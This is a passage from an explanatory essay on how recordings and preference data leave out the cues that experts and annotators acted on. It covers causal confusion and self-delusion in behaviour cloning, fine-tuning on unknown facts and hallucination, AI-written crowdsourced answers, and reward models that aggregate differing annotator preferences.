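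One response is to restrict what the teacher can use. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) does this for artificial teachers, which learn by trial and error in a simulator. The method learns a compressed description of each scene that can be computed from either the teacher's or the student's sensors, and the teacher acts on that description alone. In one test maze, the student sees only the three squares in front of it and has to turn to look around. An unrestricted teacher sees all the neighbouring squares, so it has no reason to turn. The restricted teachers were easier to imitate, and their students outperformed those trained with earlier methods.

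Human demonstrators can't be retrained like this, but a data collector can cover part of their screen. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people play maze games while seeing only the squares around them, and steer a robot arm to insert a peg without seeing the shape of the hole. The recordings still included the hidden information. These demonstrators had to explore, and clones trained on their recordings did better on new mazes and shapes than clones of fully informed demonstrators.

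The researchers also derived a limit on how far a clone can fall short on new tasks. One term in it grows with √(I/m), where I measures how much information about the particular task the demonstrator used and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving I reduces that term as much as doubling m. This benefit is separate from closing the imitation gap, because the clones in these experiments saw more than their demonstrators did. However, a demonstrator who can't see the whole task takes longer and may make more mistakes.

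### When a clone treats its own actions as evidence

Giving the clone a memory could help because earlier events in an episode may reveal the cue, but those events include the clone's own actions.

Suppose the hazard, when there is one, lasts for the whole episode, and the expert brakes at every step. In the recordings, a first touch of the brake is always followed by more braking. Bayes' rule gives

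P(hazard | brake) = P(brake | hazard) P(hazard) / P(brake) = 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.

This is correct when the expert is driving. When the clone drives, its first action is a random draw unrelated to the hazard. If it then applies the same rule to its own history, it repeats that first action, braking throughout a random 30% of episodes and driving at full speed through the rest.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and attributes it to confusing conditioning on an action with intervening. Conditioning means treating the action as evidence, which is right if whoever chose it knew the cue. Intervening, written do(a), means setting the action without knowledge of the cue. A driver who brakes at random learns nothing about the road from having braked, so P(hazard | do(brake)) stays at 0.3.

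Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert has been told which is which and always finds the prize. A model trained on the expert's games without the hint picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The model wrongly treats its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize is, when only the contents of the opened box are evidence of that.

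Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, use a gambling game to show how this plays out over repeated choices. One of five slot machines pays out three times in four, and the others pay out one time in four. The expert knows the good machine and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a clone that lacks this knowledge pulls machine 3 and wins nothing. Machine 3 started with a 20% chance of being the good one, and the loss should lower it:

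- Treating the pull as an intervention leaves only the loss as evidence, and the chance falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 8%.
- Conditioning on the pull also multiplies in the expert's habits, and the chance rises to (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75), or about 33%.

So the clone that treats its own pull as evidence about the machines becomes more confident in a machine after losing on it. In Vuorio and colleagues' simulations, these clones tended to keep repeating their first choice, while clones that treated their actions as interventions moved towards the expert's behaviour.

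The size of the effect depends on whether the clone gets more evidence from its own actions or from what happens after them. Vuorio and colleagues describe drivers who slow down because a forecast warned of ice that they can't see. A clone without the forecast might take its own high speed as a sign that there is no ice. If the wheels slip noticeably, that evidence can outweigh the false inference. The delusion is worst when the expert's actions follow the cue closely and the environment's responses are noisy. Ortega and colleagues add that very detailed observations often identify the situation anyway, which would limit the problem. They also raise the same concern about language models, which may treat a sentence they have just generated as information about the world.

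### When more information makes a clone worse

A clone can go wrong even if the recording contains the expert's real reason for acting, because the recording may also contain something that merely accompanies the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. On the road, however, it doesn't brake until the light comes on, which happens only when it brakes. A clone with the dashboard masked has to rely on the pedestrian ahead, and drives well.

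The researchers tested this by adding the previous action to the observations in several simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, they printed it on the screen as a number. Clones trained with the number predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings more accurately than clones trained without it, but played worse.

They also reprint another group's results from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The clone that received the car's recent path fitted the held-out demonstrations better than the one that didn't, but it drove only 54% as far. It also averaged 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3 for the other clone, and 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied too much to be strong evidence by themselves, but the clone that received the recent path did worse on all three driving measures. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation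 Histories* (2020) focuses on the common case in which the previous action is the misleading clue, and calls it the copycat problem.

Causal confusion and self-delusion look alike because both can produce a clone that repeats itself, but they need different remedies. In the dashboard case, the pedestrian appears in the image, so engineers can mask the light or ask the expert what to do when the light is on and the road is clear. Masking the light won't help if the pedestrian was never recorded.

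### Choosing inputs that make imitation possible

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test for whether some set of recorded inputs is enough to guarantee successful imitation. It starts with a diagram of the task that has an arrow from each cause, recorded or not, to whatever it affects. The next step is to erase the arrows that lead out of the expert's action. If the action and the outcome are still statistically related in the altered diagram, the relation must come from causes they share. Imitation can be guaranteed if and only if the learner has access to a set of recorded quantities that, once known, remove this relation. A clone that copies how the expert's action depends on those quantities will get the same results as the expert.

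Their example uses drone footage of a motorway that shows the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light the driver watches on the car in front. In a small numerical version, the driver succeeds every time, but from the footage alone the driver's choices look like tosses of a fair coin. The clone reproduces this random pattern exactly and succeeds half the time. The tail light affects both what the driver does and what the driver ought to do, and nothing in the footage can substitute for it.

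When a case fails the test, the diagram alone can't guarantee that imitation will succeed. Zhang and colleagues show that the numbers in a dataset sometimes make it possible anyway.

A related test for sequences of actions became impractical over thousands of steps. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) made it workable by assuming that causes act only within a short window of time, and tried it on simulated robots in mazes. One ant-like robot had to find its way without sensing which direction it was facing, though the expert could sense this. The robot had a compass, but wind disturbed the reading. The test excludes the compass because the relation between its reading and the expert's turns depends on the wind.

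When the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, clones with the compass did about as well as clones without it, and sometimes better. When the researchers changed the wind, behaviour cloning with the compass fell to 0% success in the medium maze. Without the compass it reached 78%, compared with 88% for the expert. In the large maze, it scored 0% with the compass and 40% without it, compared with 56% for the expert. Leaving out the compass made little difference for a human-shaped robot in a large maze, where the clones scored 5% with it and 8% without it, and the expert succeeded only 7% of the time.

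Tagor and colleagues built the disturbance themselves, so they knew the diagram. The test requires such a diagram, and nobody has one for an accountant's morning. Someone would first have to decide what the accountant might have been responding to.

### Why correction in the learner's own situations helps

Self-delusion arises because the learner has only seen histories that the expert produced. On-policy data adds guidance for situations the learner reached by itself, so it also trains on histories that its own actions produced. In DAgger, a widely used method, the learner acts, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right action, and the learner trains on these labels along with the original demonstrations.

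In the braking example, the learner brakes at random and the expert then says what to do next. Only 30% of these episodes contain a hazard, so in the other 70% the expert's label is to release the brake. After training on enough of these labels, the learner no longer treats its own first braking as evidence of a hazard and has to use what happened afterwards instead.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) prove how much this can matter over long episodes. They measure the learner's average shortfall per step relative to the expert. For on-policy training such as DAgger, the shortfall is at most ε × H, where ε is the learner's remaining error late in the episode and H is how much performance the expert loses in recovering from a mistake. If the learner eventually works out the cue, ε goes to zero and so does the shortfall. For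 training on fixed demonstrations, the limit adds up the errors from every step, including early ones when the learner couldn't yet have known the cue. They also prove that on some tasks the shortfall is that large, even though the learner's error on the expert's own histories goes to zero.

On-policy training achieves this good result only if the history eventually reveals the cue and early mistakes are recoverable. It doesn't help a car that discovers a hazard by hitting it, because the car can't undo the crash.

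Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on a five-armed version of the slot-machine game, varying how often the expert made mistakes and how noisy the feedback was. After 2,000 pulls, the on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback was at all informative. The learner trained on fixed demonstrations matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first choice indefinitely and was right one time in five. A small change in the noise could switch it from one result to the other. Fixed demonstrations worked in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, because an error-prone expert's choices are weaker evidence about the good machine and the learner therefore has less to be misled by.

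A similar pattern appeared with a simulated running robot that had to reach a hidden target speed and could sense only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Giving the robot its last five steps of history made behaviour cloning worse but caused no sharp decline under DAgger. The robot results come from only four training runs per method on two tasks, so the proof and the slot-machine results are stronger evidence.

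Swamy and colleagues' theory doesn't require a person to give corrections. A learner that can practise in the real environment or a simulator can compare its behaviour with the demonstrations and adjust. Vuorio and colleagues train a separate model to infer the cue, using data the learner gathers by exploring. Both approaches require the learner to act, which a fixed file of recordings doesn't allow.

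On-policy training also can't supply a cue that the learner can't infer. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) examines this problem in language models. A student model writes its own solution while a teacher model that has seen the answer indicates which words should come next. The teacher's word choices can depend on the answer, so the student may be unable to reach them by reasoning, and the training can then push it towards shortcuts. The teacher's reliability also fell sharply when the extra material it was given grew longer.

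### Disturbances that nobody saw

A recording can omit things the expert knew, as in the cases so far, or things the expert didn't know either. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes the two with an example from airline pricing. Experts set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the dataset omits. Operating costs also affect the final price, but the experts don't know the current costs when they set the margin, and the dataset omits those too.

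A clone can learn a rule that nobody followed when its data leaves out costs that affected prices. Suppose fuel costs jump for two days, and the seller charges more on both days. Monday's higher price reduces Monday's sales. The recording shows only poor sales followed by a high price on Tuesday, so the clone learns to raise prices after poor sales.

A longer history doesn't solve this, because the misleading pattern is in the history. In Shao and colleagues' simulated ticket market, behaviour cloning earned about as much as random pricing, with or without history. Their method relies on the fact that many disturbances fade. If fuel costs from more than k steps ago don't affect today's costs, the record up to that point is unrelated to today's disturbance. The method requires the clone's actions to match the recorded actions on average among cases with the same older history. Today's disturbance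 averages out across those cases, while the older history still holds some information about the season.

This method came closest to the expert in the ticket market and in three simulated robot tasks. Its lead shrank as k grew, and at 20 steps it did little better than a method that ignored the season, since events that far back are little help in predicting current demand. It assumes that the disturbance simply adds to the expert's intended action, and that the designer knows k or an upper limit on it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that k usually can't be checked from the data, and that the method is unsuitable for some fields, including much of healthcare.

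### When a gap is harmless

A missing cue does no damage if it didn't affect the action. Then π_E(a|o,u) is the same for every *u*, and the average equals the expert's behaviour. This condition may hold only in some situations. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, consider recordings that leave out the speed limit. A clone trained on them averages the expert's speeds, so it may drive too fast on a winding road and too slowly on a motorway. In heavy traffic the limit doesn't influence the expert, so the clone can drive just as well without it.

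The gap is also harmless if the learner can infer the cue from what it does receive. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives the example of a driver who responds to car horns in a recording without sound. The horns depend on the cars in front, behind and to the side. A clone with cameras facing all three ways can work out when a horn would sound and match the driver exactly. Without the side cameras, it succeeds half the time at best. Inferring the cue from history is harder, because the learner also has to avoid treating its own actions as evidence. The learner has time to improve its guess if the cue stays fixed during the episode, but not if the cue changes at every step and leaves only a brief trace.

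Finally, a missing cue may affect which action people choose but not whether it succeeds. Some people save a file from the menu and others use a keyboard shortcut, perhaps because of a sore wrist. A clone that uses each method as often as they did will still save the file every time, because it always picks one method or the other. But if half the demonstrators steer left around a tree and half steer right, a model trained to output the average steering angle will hit the tree. In a sequence of actions, a later action can sometimes make an earlier error irrelevant, and Kumor and colleagues' test allows for this.

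The cracked desk in the invoice example meets none of these conditions. It changed the number the accountant typed, nothing on the screen revealed it, and the wrong number would have held up the payment. The customer's habit of holding back mismatched invoices also changed what the accountant did and affected the payment. But a clone that saw the customer's real name and enough of that customer's earlier invoices could have learned to correct the invoice instead of sending a credit note, and replacing the name with an invented one prevented this.

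## What is missing from the answers contractors write?

A model trained to imitate a driver makes mistakes when the driver acted on a cue that the recording lacks. In a written answer, the missing cue is often what the writer knew. Suppose three contractors answer a question about a furniture firm with the same sentence, "The firm opened in 1987." One remembers the date, another found it on the firm's website, and the third is guessing. The dataset doesn't record this difference. If a fourth contractor leaves out the date, the dataset doesn't show whether they didn't know it, weren't sure of it, or thought it irrelevant.

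### The argument that copied facts teach guessing

John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued in a talk that training on such answers can make a model state facts without grounds. Goldberg (2023) develops the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, writing that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". If the model has already learned a fact from web text, copying the contractor's answer strengthens the link between question and fact. If it hasn't, it may simply memorise that one answer, which does little harm. But developers want training to carry over to new questions, and in this case the model learns to answer them confidently even when it doesn't have the facts.

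The argument covers only questions the model must answer from its own knowledge. If the prompt contains a text to summarise, the model has the same material as the writer, and copying the writer's summary works well.

Recording what each writer knew wouldn't solve the problem by itself. A model that lacks the date learns the same lesson whether the contractor remembered 1987 or looked it up. Developers would also need to know which facts the model has learned, and Goldberg points out that they don't know this.

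The opposite mismatch can also occur, when the model has information that the contractor lacks. If the contractor writes "I don't know", training teaches the model to withhold that information. Goldberg raised this problem about models that copy other models' answers, but it applies equally to models that copy people's.

Goldberg concluded that developers must use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and loses points for false ones. A reader of the post objected that Ouyang and colleagues had found the opposite, since their model made up facts less often when trained only on written answers than after further training with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest model. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still describes the effect of human-feedback training on false answers as debated.

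### Tests with known and unknown facts

Testing the argument requires finding out which facts a model holds. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, collected 170 answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2-S model, varying the examples in the prompt and the randomness of the output. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. For instance, the model's answers to a question about where Benedict is included Louisiana and Texas but never Hubbard County. The researchers then trained copies of the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

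The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions had become worse. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. The drop was larger when every training fact was unknown. On questions the original model had consistently answered correctly, accuracy was 96% at the best stopping point and 56% after 50 passes through the training set.

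Errors also increased on types of question missing from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) looked more directly at what a model does when it lacks the fact. It proposed that the model learns a single best guess for all unfamiliar questions, just as any clone averages when a cue is missing. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on each of two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half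 C.

Kang and colleagues then used trivia questions to see what "I don't know" teaches:

- A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more and more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar.
- When the training answer to each unfamiliar question was "I don't know", the model said this more often as questions became less familiar.
- When the same number of "I don't know" answers had no connection to what the model knew, it said "I don't know" about as often to familiar questions as to unfamiliar ones.

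The last result comes closest to testing the reverse case, though it probably overstates the harm from real contractors. Facts that people don't know are often rare on the web too, so a contractor's "I don't know" should match the model's gaps better than a random label does.

Even well-matched labels can reduce the number of right answers. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", wrong answers fell from 57% of test questions to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. Some of the lost right answers may have been lucky guesses.

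In both experiments, a mismatch between the training answers and the model's knowledge changed the model's output. But the questions came from public collections, not from contractors at work, and nobody varied what a writer knew or had looked up. We therefore can't tell from these results how common the mismatch is in commercial datasets.

### Guessing or forgetting?

Newer work confirms the drop in accuracy but disputes its cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three open models. In the main example, they trained a model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on known facts left out of training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed steady when the training set contained only known facts.

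Unknown facts do more harm when the names in them look realistic. This suggests that the model isn't just picking up a general habit of guessing, since any unknown facts should then do similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Training on 10,000 invented places lowered accuracy on known facts by 10.3 points with realistic names and 2.1 points with codes. Mixtures of name and code fell in between. With a million invented places, the drop was 39 points with realistic names and at most 4 with codes.

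Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones, so a model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece becomes more likely to put Milan there. If so, much of the damage Gekhman and colleagues measured was forgetting. But a habit of guessing only about realistic names would also fit these results. Kaplan and colleagues tested questions the model could answer before training, whereas Schulman and Goldberg were mainly worried about questions it never could, so the findings don't undermine Kang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar questions.

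The dispute matters because forgetting can be remedied without any information about the writer. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its own earlier outputs, which cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new facts. They also tried 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Ordinary training on these left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below where it started. The harm from everyday instruction data may therefore be fairly small.

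The damage from unfamiliar facts may also depend on how they are distributed. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that false answers depended more on how unfamiliar a particular type of knowledge was than on the overall share of new facts. Unfamiliar facts in contractors' answers might therefore do more damage if they all concern one obscure specialty than if the same number are scattered across subjects. Adding a few known facts late in training reduced the errors.

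### Tests that reward guessing

Models might state false facts even if contractors' answers never went beyond what the models knew. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem begins with training on web text and persists because of how developers score models. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. In a simplified setting, they prove that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model with no further training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

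Later training could correct this, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer.

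Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four models, which was to answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers wrote the scoring rule into each question, the safeguard improved all four models' scores.

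This work doesn't measure how much contractors' answers contribute to false statements, but it suggests that much of the guessing would remain even with a perfect record of what every writer knew. The two explanations are compatible, and Kang and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning support both. They gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When the model also lost 3 points for abstaining, it guessed on unfamiliar questions. When there was no penalty for abstaining, answering raised its expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model increasingly abstained as questions became less familiar.

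Goldberg's remedy therefore works only if the scoring makes admitting ignorance worthwhile. Goldberg suggested a high score for right answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for errors, but warned that this was hard to get right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

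### Sources and drafts that the dataset does not keep

A dataset of prompts and answers doesn't record which web pages a contractor consulted. The nearest evidence on whether this matters is an experiment by Lin and colleagues, which Gekhman and colleagues summarise. Lin and colleagues trained a model on answers that a language model wrote either unaided or with access to retrieved documents. Training on the answers written with documents made the model less factual, even though one would expect the documents to make those answers more accurate. Gekhman and colleagues think the documents introduced facts that the trained model hadn't already learned.

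A language model wrote those answers, so we can learn little from the experiment about how often contractors cause the same problem. Goldberg's distinction between questions suggests fixing the problem by keeping the source and putting it in the prompt, so that the model would learn to answer from a text. This should help a model that can search the web when people use it, but would help less if the model has to rely on memory.

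Drafts are usually missing too. The work files that OpenAI collects from contractors can range from code repositories to PDFs, according to *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs*. A repository normally keeps earlier versions and notes on each change, while a PDF shows only the finished page.

Drafts could also show which other answers the writer would have accepted. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study the common case in which a question has many correct answers but the demonstration gives only one. Ordinary training teaches a model to match how often demonstrators give each answer, but their choices among correct answers may follow no pattern that a model can learn. Joshi and colleagues prove that such training can fail even in simple cases. They also describe a method for learning which answers are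 correct, and it doesn't need more demonstrations when a question has more correct answers. A better training method might therefore make up for some missing alternatives even if no one saves drafts.

### Answers that a chatbot wrote

A contractor may paste in a chatbot's answer without saying so, and the answer is then recorded as human-written. This recreates the knowledge mismatch, because the answer may contain facts that the chatbot learned and the new model didn't.

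The newest measured rates of suspected AI use come from online surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked 250 people in the United States for their views on drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and logged their typing, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs.

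The Prolific figure represents only four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Xu and Malkin had no certain way to tell who had used AI. Earlier studies they cite estimated AI use at 33–46% for a summarising task on Mechanical Turk, and 34% of participants in another online survey admitted using AI.

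None of these people were writing answers to train a model, and nobody appears to have published a rate for contractors who do. Contractors may face stricter screening than survey participants, but they write longer answers, which gives them more reason to seek help.

The suspected AI answers differed from the others in ways that would matter for training. When participants were asked how drone operators should handle personal data, the suspected AI answers had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the rest, and resembled each other more closely. Only 11% included a request to delete the data, compared with 30% of the other answers. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

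Asking people about AI use or trying to restrict it isn't enough to solve the problem. Every Prolific participant denied using AI, including those the logs flagged. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. When 50 people on Prolific were politely asked not to use AI, no answers were flagged, though the drop from four could be chance.

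Researchers who collect written answers often rely on weaker signals. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had gathered free-text answers online, 38 of them to train machine-learning models. Of the 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Nearly two thirds of those 44 cited unusually fast completion as a sign, but the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6, though this difference could be due to chance. Just over half of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, about a quarter kept them with a label, and six kept them without any special treatment.

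## What is missing from ratings and comparisons?

A contractor's written answer gives the model some facts and sentences to copy, while a comparison of two answers records only which one the annotator chose. Suppose a developer has three draft emails telling the furniture firm's customer about the cracked desk. Draft A gives only the corrected total. Draft B adds a two-sentence apology. Draft C makes the same apology in clumsier words. An annotator compares A with B and picks A.

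The stored comparison usually omits:

- who judged, perhaps an accountant or a student who has never sent an invoice
- the purpose the annotator had in mind, such as getting paid quickly or keeping the customer
- the guidelines, which may have told annotators to reward brevity
- the time and tools available, including whether the annotator could check the total against the delivery note
- the strength of the preference
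- the reason for it

Some projects record more than which response won. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" and could add notes. But a standard reward model receives only the texts and the winner, so it doesn't get the other details even if somebody recorded them.

### One score for many judges

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two outputs' scores into the probability that an annotator chooses one over the other. It assumes that each output has a single true score and that annotators depart from it only at random. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when annotators differ for reasons the data omit, a reward model learns to rank outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each output by the average probability that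 it beats the alternatives.

The proof rests on what happens when training has finished. If P(y beats z) is the share of annotators who prefer output y to output z, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for every y,

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y beats z), summed over the other outputs z.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y, and the right side is the number y actually gets. Raising y's score raises the left side, so an output with a higher average win rate gets a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation back to the mathematician Zermelo. They note that the result describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each output any score.

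Suppose 55% of annotators imagine a busy payments clerk and rank the email drafts A, B, C. The other 45% imagine a long-time customer and rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer the draft in each row to the draft in each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Draft B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
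| Draft C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

Draft B gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of Borda's rule, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head. With C's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B. The model therefore predicts that 63% of annotators will prefer B to A, but only 45% do. Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people wouldn't correct this.

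Draft C changes which of the other two drafts wins. Without it, A would have beaten B by 55 to 45, even though every annotator's opinion of A and B would have been the same. C is little more than a bad paraphrase of B, and language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates of this kind. They also describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours, though somebody still has to decide when two answers count as close.

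Many developers clean their data before training by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which can also change which output comes first. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first.

Annotators who understood the rule could exploit it. If the 55% who like A pretended to rank C above B, B's average would fall to 0.45 and A would win with 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that reward learning gives annotators this incentive, though they don't report any cases of it.

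### Whose preference, and how strong?

Email B may still be the right one to send, even though only 45% of people prefer it. If the 55% who prefer A find B's apology slightly long, while the 45% find its absence from A rude, B does more good on average. If the 55% feel strongly and the 45% hardly care, A does more good. The stored choices would be identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each output from comparisons like these, even if the number of comparisons is unlimited.

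Their main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on university admissions. Its users vote on whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, worth −1 to them, while it is worth +20 to the other 20%. The average is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of users vote against it, and training on the votes teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

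Pooling annotators' preferences can also produce a result that none of them wants. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators comparing coffees at different temperatures, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot. Because the dataset didn't record who had judged which pair, their strong but opposite preferences looked like one person choosing at random, and a model trained on the pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee.

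The same thing happened with text. The researchers built one artificial annotator that favoured sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another that favoured sentences of 30 to 50. A language model trained on a mixture of their choices wrote many more medium-length sentences than suited either annotator's preferences. When a single artificial annotator favoured both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The failure therefore came from treating two annotators' choices as if one had made them all, not from the variety of lengths.

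Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, by training a model that assumed there were two people. The same approach failed on the sentences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. However, Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons from each person are enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

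In both cases the extra information comes from keeping one person's judgements together. Labelling each judgement with a random number assigned to its annotator would do this without revealing names. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors already ranked several outputs at once, but developers often split such rankings into separate pairs, and people using the data then can't tell which pairs came from the same ranking.

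### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each output. One version predicts an average and a variance, and the other predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide spread suggests that the judgement depends on something missing from the data. The researchers summarise this for a whole dataset with r², the share of the variation in scores that the outputs account for. An r² of 1 would mean that hidden context had no effect.

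The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest reply in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on all the comparisons gets no information about which criterion the annotator used. The researchers knew this hidden context, so they could check whether the method detected it. With the average-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. The other version showed the same pattern at lower values.

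The researchers then tried to use the spread for safety. They took jailbreaks, which are prompts people had written to trick chatbots into harmful replies, and paired each with one safe reply and one harmful reply. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about which of two ordinary replies was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
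|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread of scores, using the average | Both halves | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spread of scores, using the low end | Both halves | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from the version that gives each possible score a probability. Predicting a spread didn't help by itself, since the average of the predicted scores did slightly worse than the standard model. Judging each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores did help, because it penalises replies that look good by one standard and terrible by the other. This cut the failure rate from 25.1% to 13.4% but lowered agreement on helpfulness by two points.

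These figures describe how reward models scored pairs of replies, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with those models. The low-end rule also isn't safe for every kind of hidden context. Scores for information about the Pell Grant also vary widely, and the low end reflects the mild annoyance of richer students, so the rule would lower that information's score. A developer can tell from a wide spread that something is missing, but not what it is.

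### Judgements that reverse when the context is stated

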